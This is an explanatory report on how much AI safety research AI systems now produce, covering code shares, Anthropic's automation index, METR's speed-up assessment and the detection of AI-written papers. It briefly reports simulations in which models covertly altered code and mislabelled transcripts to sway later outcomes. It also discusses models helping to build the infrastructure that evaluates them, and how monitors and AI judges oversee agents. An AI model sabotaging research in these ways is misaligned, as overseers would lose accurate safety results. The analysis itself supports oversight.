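# How Much AI Safety Research Is Produced by AI Systems, and How to Track It

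## What counts as safety research produced by AI?

AI safety research is work meant to make AI systems behave as intended, or to test whether they do. It includes papers, code, evaluations (structured tests of what a system can do or tends to do) and the risk reports that AI companies publish. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it. AI systems now write much of the code and do a growing share of the analysis, writing and checking.

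The systems in question are large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of it and are then trained further to follow instructions. A chatbot is such a model in a conversation window. An agent is the same kind of model with tools that let it open files, run code, read the result and choose its next step without a person typing each instruction. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes how its own staff moved from chatbots to agents. From 2023, staff copied short snippets of code out of chatbots. From 2025, agents edited whole files, and by 2026 they were running code themselves and handing hours of work to other agents.

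### Who does the research and what it feeds

Large AI companies employ many safety researchers, and others work at non-profits, universities, startups and government institutes. Researchers from these groups also work together. For example, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, who study how AI agents misbehave in simulations, come from Anthropic, a startup called Theorem, the training programme MATS and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Outside testers depend on the companies for access. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates models, is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but the companies it evaluates supply the access and model usage it needs.

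Definitions of AI research and development (AI R&D) differ on whether they include safety research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes it, while *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for work that improves what AI systems can do. A company's figure for how much of its "AI R&D" is automated may therefore exclude safety research, or combine it with a much larger body of other engineering.

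Much safety research ends up in a safety assessment, an overall judgement of how dangerous a given AI system is. Anthropic publishes a "system card" of test results with each model it releases. It also plans a broader report every three to six months on all its models, including those it runs only internally. The first of these, *Risk Report* (2026), rated the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models "very low but not negligible" and concluded that the company's continued development and deployment of AI passed a cost-benefit test for society.

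The case behind the sabotage rating had four steps. First, Anthropic based its starting expectations on experience with earlier models and with what training rewards. Second, an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, found no evidence that the model had dangerous, consistent aims of its own. Third, Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such aims from an assessment of that kind. Fourth, it argued that the model's limited ability to reason unseen and carry out long plans would make ambitious harm very difficult while security and monitoring were in place. METR (2026), which reviewed the case in March, reported that the second step draws on simulated scenarios, attempts to read the model's internal workings, monitoring of pilot use, and external testing. Each of these is a research project with its own code and judgement calls,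 and a mistake in any of them can affect the rating.

The ratings and test results bear on release decisions. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained that it withheld the model from general release because of a large jump in capabilities, and offered it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. In the later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but still deployed Fable 5.1. The assessments have also grown longer, and the August 2026 risk report ran to 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on it.

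### The 2023 plan to automate alignment research

Alignment is the part of safety research concerned with a system's aims. OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) that it would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", and pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a four-year effort. It reasoned that people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so training methods that rely on human judgement would eventually fail. Jan Leike, who led the programme with Ilya Sutskever, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the second half of the plan was to ask the automated researcher to work out how to align superintelligence.

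### The stages of a project

A research project passes through roughly seven stages: idea, design, code, running, analysis, writing and review. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, is a convenient guide to these stages because it gave AI agents a part in each one. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had to train small open models to avoid unwanted behaviours such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false).

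People chose the ten habits and the benchmarks (standard tests) for measuring success. Four agents then surveyed the literature. Five more worked in parallel, each searching the web, ranking a few candidate methods and choosing one. So the agents came up with ideas for solving a problem that people had picked. Anthropic describes the same division of work at the company, where staff still choose which problems matter and which results to trust. AI can also help sort ideas before anyone tests them. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

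Design means deciding what to compare, on which data, and what result would count as success. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents did only part of this work. They designed the training method and built its data, but had no say in how success was measured. They never saw the test examples, and their briefing did not mention a further, hidden benchmark.

The next stage is writing the code, where AI has gone furthest. An agent can write the training program, the test harness and the scripts that connect them, and debug all three. Running the experiment may take one command, or days of monitoring a job that runs on many machines. Agents do some of this too. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else, and in about two hours Claude found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed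 a fix.

AI's part in the analysis is easy to overlook. AI systems draw charts, look for patterns across runs, and serve as model judges, which grade the output of another model or of a person. Toner and colleagues found model judges used "at massive scale" to filter training data, in safety training, and to grade solutions. Some of the benchmarks in Chen and colleagues' study use a model judge, while others apply a fixed rule. A few lines of code can call a judge that grades thousands of answers, so counting lines captures little of AI's contribution, even though the paper's main number may come entirely from those grades.

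Before training began, each agent drafted a short paper on its method, covering the motivation, related work, data and settings. The system then froze the text so that no agent could change its reasons to fit the result. One AI monitor reviewed the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test data, and another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed in substance. Similarly, an automated Claude reviewer at Anthropic reads every proposed change to the company's own software before it is merged into the shared codebase. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service.

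### One invented paper, three AI shares

A contribution is one identifiable piece of a project, such as an idea, a design choice, a block of code, an analysis, a paragraph, or a review. The AI share is the fraction of contributions that AI systems made, so it depends on what one counts as a contribution.

A hypothetical paper tests whether a model behaves better when it can tell that it is being tested. The project has 5,000 lines of code. The research team divided the work into 20 tasks and can name six research decisions: what question to ask, which model to test, what counts as bad behaviour, what to compare it with, which failed runs to throw out, and what to conclude.

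| Unit | Total | By AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 5,000 | 4,600 written | 92% |
| Tasks | 20 | 11 led | 55% |
| Research decisions | 6 | 1 made | 17% |

The AI share of the paper is undefined until someone specifies the unit being counted. A newspaper could correctly report that AI produced 92% of this research, and the authors could correctly reply that people made 83% of the decisions. Averaging the three figures does not help, because lines and decisions have no common measure.

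Each figure can also change when the work itself has not. If the AI system writes wordier code and needs 9,200 lines for the same job, while the human lines stay at 400, the AI share by lines rises to 9,200 out of 9,600, or 96%. If the authors instead split each of the nine tasks that people led into two, the AI share by tasks falls to 11 out of 29, or 38%. With only six decisions, reclassifying one moves the share by 17 percentage points.

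A small share of the work can also have a large influence on the result. Suppose the AI system's only decision was which failed runs to discard. If those were mostly runs in which the model misbehaved, discarding them could reverse the paper's finding, while most of the 4,600 lines might be routine code that any competent programmer would have written in much the same way.

Published figures differ in the same way. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, but warned that counting lines of code measures quantity rather than quality. In September, the company said that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The second figure comes from a set of measures the company proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier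 labs*. The two numbers differ mostly because they use different units, and neither isolates safety research.

### Why the origin of the work matters

In safety research, the AI system doing the work may be the system under study or a closely related one, because companies use their best current models to build and test the next ones. An AI system that helps to study tumours has no such connection to them. In most sciences, it may not matter much whether a person or an AI wrote the analysis script, as long as it is correct.

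In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had used the model, under time pressure, to debug the software that would evaluate that same model. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could in this way "influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* objects that Anthropic named the problem and then largely dismissed it because it had found no evidence of dangerous aims. The objection has force, since that finding is only as reliable as the tests behind it. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentator goes further and describes most of the card as "Claude evaluating Claude", with little or no human supervision. That is one reader's impression, and without a breakdown of who did what, outsiders can hardly confirm or refute it.

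A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend. These aims might arise by accident in training, or somebody might plant them. Sabotage here means that an AI system deliberately spoils research. (Anthropic's *Risk Report* uses the word more broadly and includes safety results that a model alters "inadvertently".) Lynch and colleagues have seen behaviour resembling deliberate sabotage in simulations, where models covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Simulations show that a model can act this way under the conditions their designers built, but they provide little evidence of how often it would in ordinary work. Honest error deserves at least as much attention. If a model writes an experiment and a copy of that model checks it, both may miss the same mistake.

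Origin arguably matters less than this suggests. Chen and colleagues argue that their kind of project is comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a method works. They kept the scoring separate from the agents, and the small models being repaired were not Claude models. But the monitor that approved the code was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that wrote it, and model judges scored part of the results. The argument is strongest where a fixed rule can score the outcome and weakest for fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success, such as judging how dangerous a model is overall.

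Where no such rule exists, people have to rely on oversight. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for instance by reviewing AI output for errors. Their term "oversight gap" refers to the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. AI can widen or narrow this gap. Agents produce more code and experiments than people can readily review, but they also leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor them continuously in a way that no human employee would accept.

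Overseers can learn where AI did the work from two kinds of document, disclosures and contribution records. A disclosure is an author's statement of how AI was used, usually for a whole paper. A contribution record, also called provenance, is a stored account of who or what made each contribution, with which model and inputs, and who checked it. For the invented paper, "we used AI tools for coding and data analysis" would be a truthful disclosure. A contribution record would let a reader work out all three shares and see that the AI system chose which runs to throw out.

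## How much research do AI systems do inside AI companies?

The longest series of figures comes from Anthropic and covers the share of its code that Claude writes. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026, the share had passed 80%. In October 2026, the news site Infobae, citing Anthropic's securities filing, reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

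Some of the rise between May and September may come from a change in what Anthropic counted. For May, it counted lines that reached its production software and that its tools could trace to Claude. People wrote less than the remaining fifth, because the tools miss some of Claude's code and ordinary programs generate other lines automatically. By then, the company's leaders were estimating that Claude's share was 90% or more if scripts and experimental code were included. That wider count is probably closer to safety research, where much of the code is scripts that run one experiment and never become part of a product.

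The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have started. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Other additions may be worth little. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, guessed in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code of very low value.

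### Anthropic's automation index

Writing code is only one stage of research. In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which is meant to cover all of its AI research and development.

Anthropic began by listing the tasks its staff do. In each week of July 2026, it sampled 20% of the relevant staff, and a Claude agent extracted about 15,000 tasks from their work records, Slack messages and other documents. Anthropic then grouped these into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site. Anthropic then froze the list so that later ratings would cover the same kinds of work.

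To rate a month, Claude investigates how staff did each category of work and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigns the category an automation level from 0 to 5, on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. At level 0, no AI is used. The middle levels range from AI that assists to AI that collaborates. At level 4, AI "leads", doing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person only supervises. At level 5, it works without human involvement.

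By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. None of the work was at level 5. More than 90% was at "collaborates" or above, so roughly two-thirds of the total was at "collaborates", just below the threshold for counting as led by Claude. With so much work just below the threshold, a modest improvement in the models can move a lot of it across at once. That may explain part of the jump since February, and it could produce another.

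A frozen list of kinds of work works like the fixed basket of goods in a consumer price index. An index based on the list rises only when AI takes over more of that work, not when staff move into tasks that AI does well.

A fixed basket does not account for changes in the work people do. If people spend more of their time next year directing agents and checking what they produce, in ways that did not exist in July 2026, the basket will leave out those hours and the index will overstate AI's part in the company's work. The basket also leaves out new work that AI makes practical to attempt, like the 800 fixes, and because AI does nearly all of that work, leaving it out makes the index understate AI's part. It is hard to guess which effect is larger. The February figure may also be inaccurate, because it applies July's list of tasks to a month when staff may have been doing rather different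 work.

The list also depends on written records. An agent can find a task that somebody discussed in Slack, but it may find no trace of an hour that a researcher spent working out why an experiment would be pointless. People probably do more of that kind of work than AI systems do.

Anthropic compared the judge model's ratings with those of staff. The model and a staff member chose exactly the same level 59% of the time, while two staff members did so only 35% of the time. This gap could arise because the model tracks the average opinion of staff and individuals scatter around it, so it doesn't show that the model is a better rater than the people. Suppose that every category has a consensus level, that the model always gives it, and that each person gives it 59% of the time, independently of the others. Two people would then both give it in 0.59 × 0.59, or 35%, of cases, which matches the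 observed figure almost exactly. (Pairs who agreed on another level would add a little.) We can't tell from these agreement figures whether the average opinion is right.

Consistent bias in one direction would distort the 26% figure more than random errors would. If the judge wrongly raised a tenth of the work below level 4 to level 4, the true share would be about 18%. Claude extracted the tasks, investigated them and judged them, so an over-generous idea of what counts as leading could have affected any of the three steps. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, to monitor measures such as this one. Having those evaluators rate a sample of categories without Claude's help would test the figure better than the agreement figures do.

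### Safety research within the total

The 26% figure does not separate safety research from other research. Anthropic has published one figure that does, though it measures computing power (compute) rather than who did the work. It covers only one week, 13 to 20 July 2026, when safety took about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development. IT之家 notes that Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a leading model, so the percentage is a poor guide to overall effort.

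News reports disagree about what a second figure from the same week, 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven work, which is not specific to safety. Other coverage describes it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven work. If so, because safety takes only 6% of all research compute, safety research would be twice as AI-driven, by compute, as the company's research overall.

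AI companies use AI systems to test their models. For example, Anthropic released a tool in October 2025 called Petri, which runs tests the company calls audits. A researcher writes a few sentences describing a situation, such as an AI agent finding signs of fraud in its employer's files. An auditor model then plays the user, makes up the files and the software tools' responses, and tries over many turns to get the model under test to behave badly. Another model, acting as judge, scores each transcript for traits such as deception, and people read the transcripts with the worst scores.

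AI systems write nearly all the text in such an audit, though people still choose the situations and the traits. But the judge's scores determine which transcripts people read, and someone who reads only the worst-scoring ones is unlikely to notice problems the judge missed. Anthropic monitors its own working agents in much the same way, using models that flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and pass about 50 of them to human reviewers.

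### OpenAI's "research intern"

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set itself the goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached it. By "research intern" OpenAI means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI adds that such a system could also be an automated safety or alignment researcher, which is the hope behind its 2023 plan.

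According to the same post, researchers at the company now run coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and they contribute code faster and run more experiments than before. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

This division of work resembles Anthropic's, but the two companies' figures can't be compared. OpenAI's definition concerns what a system can do, so a system could meet it while doing a tenth of the company's research or half of it, depending on how many tasks are well defined and how often researchers hand them over. OpenAI also warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of activity, because research has many other bottlenecks. In November it published a second post with the same main title, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*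 (2026), about where the agents' performance remains uneven. The post sorts the company's measures into inputs such as agent use, the research process itself, and outputs such as experiments and lines of code changed.

### From share to speed-up

The parts of a project that don't get faster limit the overall speedup. If a project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent on coding, making coding ten times faster cuts those 40 hours to 4. The other 60 hours don't change, so the project now takes 64 hours, which is about 1.56 times faster (100/64).

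In general, let p be the fraction of the original time that goes to the part AI speeds up, and let s be how many times faster that part becomes. The speed-up of the whole, S, is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If coding takes 40% of a project's time, even instant coding would make the project only 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times faster. For a tenfold speedup in one part to double the speed of the whole project, that part must originally have taken about 56% of the time.

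The p in this formula is a share of working time, which can differ greatly from any measure of AI's share of the work. AI might write 95% of the code in the 100-hour project while p remains 0.4. Anthropic reports encountering this effect when its engineers produced more code and human code review became a bottleneck.

A safety team may spend most of the 60 untouched hours reading transcripts and deciding whether a model behaved badly. Such a team cannot speed up its work by more than a factor of 1.67 until it speeds up the reading, and the obvious way to do that is to give the reading to a model judge. The team is therefore under pressure to automate judgement as well as code, including for fuzzy tasks where nobody can reliably check the judge.

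The formula assumes that people keep doing the same project, but in practice they change what they do. One Anthropic researcher told METR that setting up a single idea used to take a day or two, so people left some experiments undone, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Trying ten ideas instead of two is a gain that the formula leaves out, though its size depends on how good the other eight ideas were.

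### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit evaluator, tried to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work with unusual access to the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment, holding about fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR did not request or receive the chance to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

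*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

The part of the case that outsiders can examine relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks to place older and newer models on one scale. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data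 about equally well.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that looking only at Anthropic's public models could suggest a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise steady pace. The newer unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible. However, the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR added models from all developers. METR suggested that the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

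METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, and that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. The 80% estimate is the least certain figure in the assessment. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

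Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information. METR disclosed that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than it was free to make. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

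Outside estimates of how much AI speeds up a company's research can depend heavily on what the company releases, as Anthropic's August risk report shows. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, with models scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two times and added that it might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

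The gap between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic has attached consequences to reaching 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company's scaling policy, which sets out when greater capability calls for stronger safeguards, has a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, provided that AI is the plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the hidden evidence. She concludes from the public text that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risks from them were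 low. Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so no one can say with confidence whether the company was above or below 2 in any given month.

These findings are about how quickly models get better at tasks with clear answers. METR did not measure whether safety research has sped up by the same factor, and there is no good reason to assume it has, because much of safety research involves tasks without clear answers.

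### Staff surveys of productivity

Companies and evaluators also ask researchers how much faster AI makes them, and the researchers report speedups much greater than twofold. A well-known METR experiment from early 2025 gives reason to distrust these estimates. Experienced open-source programmers worked on tasks that were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

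The tools have improved a lot since then, and METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer ones. METR (2026) explained in February why the new results were unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and their absence probably lowered the estimate. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. And it could not measure how long people spent on a task when they ran several agents at once. METR thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much more. Randomised experiments are the best check on people's impressions, but they get harder to run as the tools become more useful.

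So surveys have been an important source of evidence, sometimes in safety assessments. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research to a dangerous degree. In its review, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but on other grounds, including its own tests of the model.

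In March, Anthropic ran a larger poll, asking 130 people across its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, noting that many respondents may not have thought hard about the question and that METR had found such estimates to run high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be just as well off if it had no AI but its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster. The post calls this very unlikely.

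By October the number had tripled to about 12 times, the average speed-up that staff reported from the best internal model in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Under Amdahl's law, someone's whole job can go 12 times faster only if the work that still moves at human speed originally took up no more than a twelfth of their time, about 8%. Meetings alone would take up that much time for many people. It seems more likely that respondents were thinking of the tasks for which they use Claude.

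Cotra argues that the truth may nevertheless be close to what staff report. She starts from METR's finding that the overall pace of progress has doubled. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms, and only the second has sped up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total rises from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which is three times their earlier rate. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

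Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a standard economic model (Cobb-Douglas) in which the two matter equally and the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times compute. If compute for experiments grows no faster than before, making discoveries two to three times faster takes four to nine times as much effective labour. The faster pace also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so sustaining it takes more and more labour. Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of about 10 times, says that substantially more or less is plausible, and notes that the estimate is surprisingly close to the 12 in the Slack polls.

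The match provides less support than it seems to, because the answer depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. If labour had twice the weight of compute, the same two-to-threefold gain in discovery would need only about 3 to 5 times the labour. If labour had half the weight, it would need 8 to 27 times. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom Cotra thanks for help with the modelling, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, so well-informed people recently expected much smaller gains. The general argument is more reliable than the specific estimate. Labour is only one input to progress, so researchers could be working many times faster at a company whose models improve only twice as fast.

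## How much of papers and peer reviews do AI systems write?

AI companies can count the code their models write because they hold the logs. Readers of a published paper usually have only the finished text, and few authors say in it how they used AI. Most estimates for papers and peer reviews therefore rely on traces that language models leave in prose. These methods measure only the share of the text that AI wrote, so a paper could score zero on all of them even if an AI system wrote its code, ran its experiments and chose which results to keep.

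Much of the evidence comes from three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which publish full papers and are about as prestigious in their field as journals. Reviewers, many of them authors of other submissions, score each paper and comment on it. More senior researchers, called area chairs, then use the reviews to recommend a decision. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. This growing workload gives reviewers good reason to look for help.

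### Estimating the AI share of a collection

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to estimate how much of a collection of text AI has modified, and later studies have reused it. The method relies on language models using some words far more often than people do, and it doesn't try to decide who wrote any particular text. In the reviews for ICLR 2024, the first after ChatGPT's release, "meticulous" was about 35 times as likely to occur in a sentence as before, and "commendable" about 10 times.

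A single word is enough to show the principle. Suppose "meticulous" occurs in 1 of every 1,000 sentences that people write and in 31 of every 1,000 that a model writes. If it occurs in 4 of every 1,000 sentences in a new collection, the share α that came from a model must satisfy

0.001 × (1 − α) + 0.031 × α = 0.004

so α is 0.1, or 10%.

The full method uses all non-technical adjectives at once. Let p(t) be the fraction of human sentences that contain the adjective t, and q(t) the same fraction for AI sentences. Treating adjectives as independent of each other, the probability that a sentence x by a person has exactly the adjectives it does is

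P_human(x) = ∏ p(t) over the adjectives in x × ∏ (1 − p(t)) over the adjectives not in x

P_AI(x) is the same expression with q in place of p. If a model wrote a share α of the sentences, each sentence is a draw from the mixture (1 − α)·P_human + α·P_AI. The estimate is the value of α that makes the whole collection most likely, which means the value that maximises

L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)·P_human(xᵢ) + α·P_AI(xᵢ)]

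Liang and colleagues took the human rates from ICLR reviews of 2018 to 2022. For the AI rates, they had a model review papers from those years using the conference's reviewer instructions. They then tested the estimator on mixtures of human and AI text with known AI shares of 0 to 25%. Its errors stayed below 1.8 percentage points for ICLR and NeurIPS reviews and below 2.4 for reviews from CoRL, a robotics conference.

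Two further tests indicate that α is closer to a measure of who worded the review than of who judged the paper. When ChatGPT only corrected the grammar of human reviews, the estimate barely changed. When it expanded a person's bullet points into a full review, the estimator counted the result as AI text, although the criticisms were the person's own.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the two sets of word rates, which both change over time as models change and authors learn to remove words that have become notorious. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, examined the full text of 207,111 papers and found that the excess of such words in AI-assisted writing more than halved between 2023 and 2026. Using fixed rates would make this look like a fall in AI use. Saad and Ting let the excess vary over time and calibrated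 it on 392 papers whose authors said they used a language model.

The harder problem for Saad and Ting was estimating how often people would use these words today if language models had never existed. Nobody can observe that rate, so they extended the trend from before 2020 in three different ways. Their estimate for 2025 ranged from 54% to about 80% of papers depending on the method, and fell as low as 36% when they varied other choices as well. The statistical error is small by comparison, at about 8 points either way, because there are so many papers.

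### Judging a single text

A conference that wants to act on one suspicious review needs a classifier, a program trained on texts of known origin to estimate whether a new text is AI-generated. Many of the studies below use a commercial classifier called Pangram. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) explains that Pangram splits a long document into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags each window it rates as more than 75% likely to contain AI-generated text. A paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A score of 100% therefore means that Pangram flagged every window, but people may still have written some of the text.

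A classifier's sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of human texts that it flags. The probability that a flagged text is AI-written depends on both rates and on how common AI texts are.

When AI writes a smaller share of reviews, a larger share of a detector's flags are wrong. For example, suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate checks 1,000 reviews. If AI wrote 200 of them, the detector flags 160 of those and 8 of the 800 human reviews, so about 95% of its flags are right. If AI wrote only 20, it flags 16 of those and about 10 of the 980 human reviews, so only about 62% of its flags are right.

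Known error rates do less harm to an estimate of the total, because one can correct for them. If a detector with sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f flags a share o of all texts, the true share is

α = (o − f) / (s − f)

In the first example, the detector flags 168 of 1,000 reviews, and (0.168 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) gives the true share of 20%. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, applied this kind of correction to Liang and colleagues' estimator. On computer science abstracts from 2020 to 2022, nearly all written before ChatGPT's release, the estimator attributed 1.9% of ordinary papers and 13.1% of literature surveys to AI. Pangram flagged none. The correction assumes that human writing still triggers false alarms at the old rate, the same assumption that troubled Saad and Ting.

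Pangram reports an overall false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 (Emi 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). With that rate and 80% sensitivity, more than 99% of flags would be correct even if AI wrote only 2% of the texts. But reviews that a person wrote and a model then polished, which many venues allow, are harder to classify than purely human ones. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports tests in which about 3% of such reviews were classified as AI-generated. At that rate, if 10,000 reviewers at a large conference polished their reviews this way, about 300 could face a false accusation.

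### AI text in papers

Elazar and Antoniak ran both methods on the titles and abstracts of computer science preprints. For ordinary research papers, the corrected mixture estimate rose from 6.2% in 2023 to 18.9% in 2025, and Pangram's figure rose from 2.7% to 23.3%. The methods work differently but give fairly similar figures for 2025. These figures probably overstate AI's part in whole papers, because they are based only on titles and abstracts. When Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, it flagged only 58% of them.

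Emi classed 61% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 in the autumn of 2025 as mostly human-written and found that 9% were more than half AI text. The shift toward AI text since then has been large. NeurIPS compared submissions from 2025 and 2026 in two of its tracks, one for position papers, which argue for a view, and one for datasets and evaluations.

| NeurIPS track and year | Score of 50% or more | Score of 90% or more | Score of 100% |
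|---|---|---|---|
| Position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| Position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |
| Datasets and evaluations, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Datasets and evaluations, 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |

The evaluations track is probably the better guide to safety research, because much of that research consists of testing models. The share of its papers with AI text in at least half their windows rose almost eightfold in a year. False alarms probably don't explain the rise, since none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness and accountability reached that threshold.

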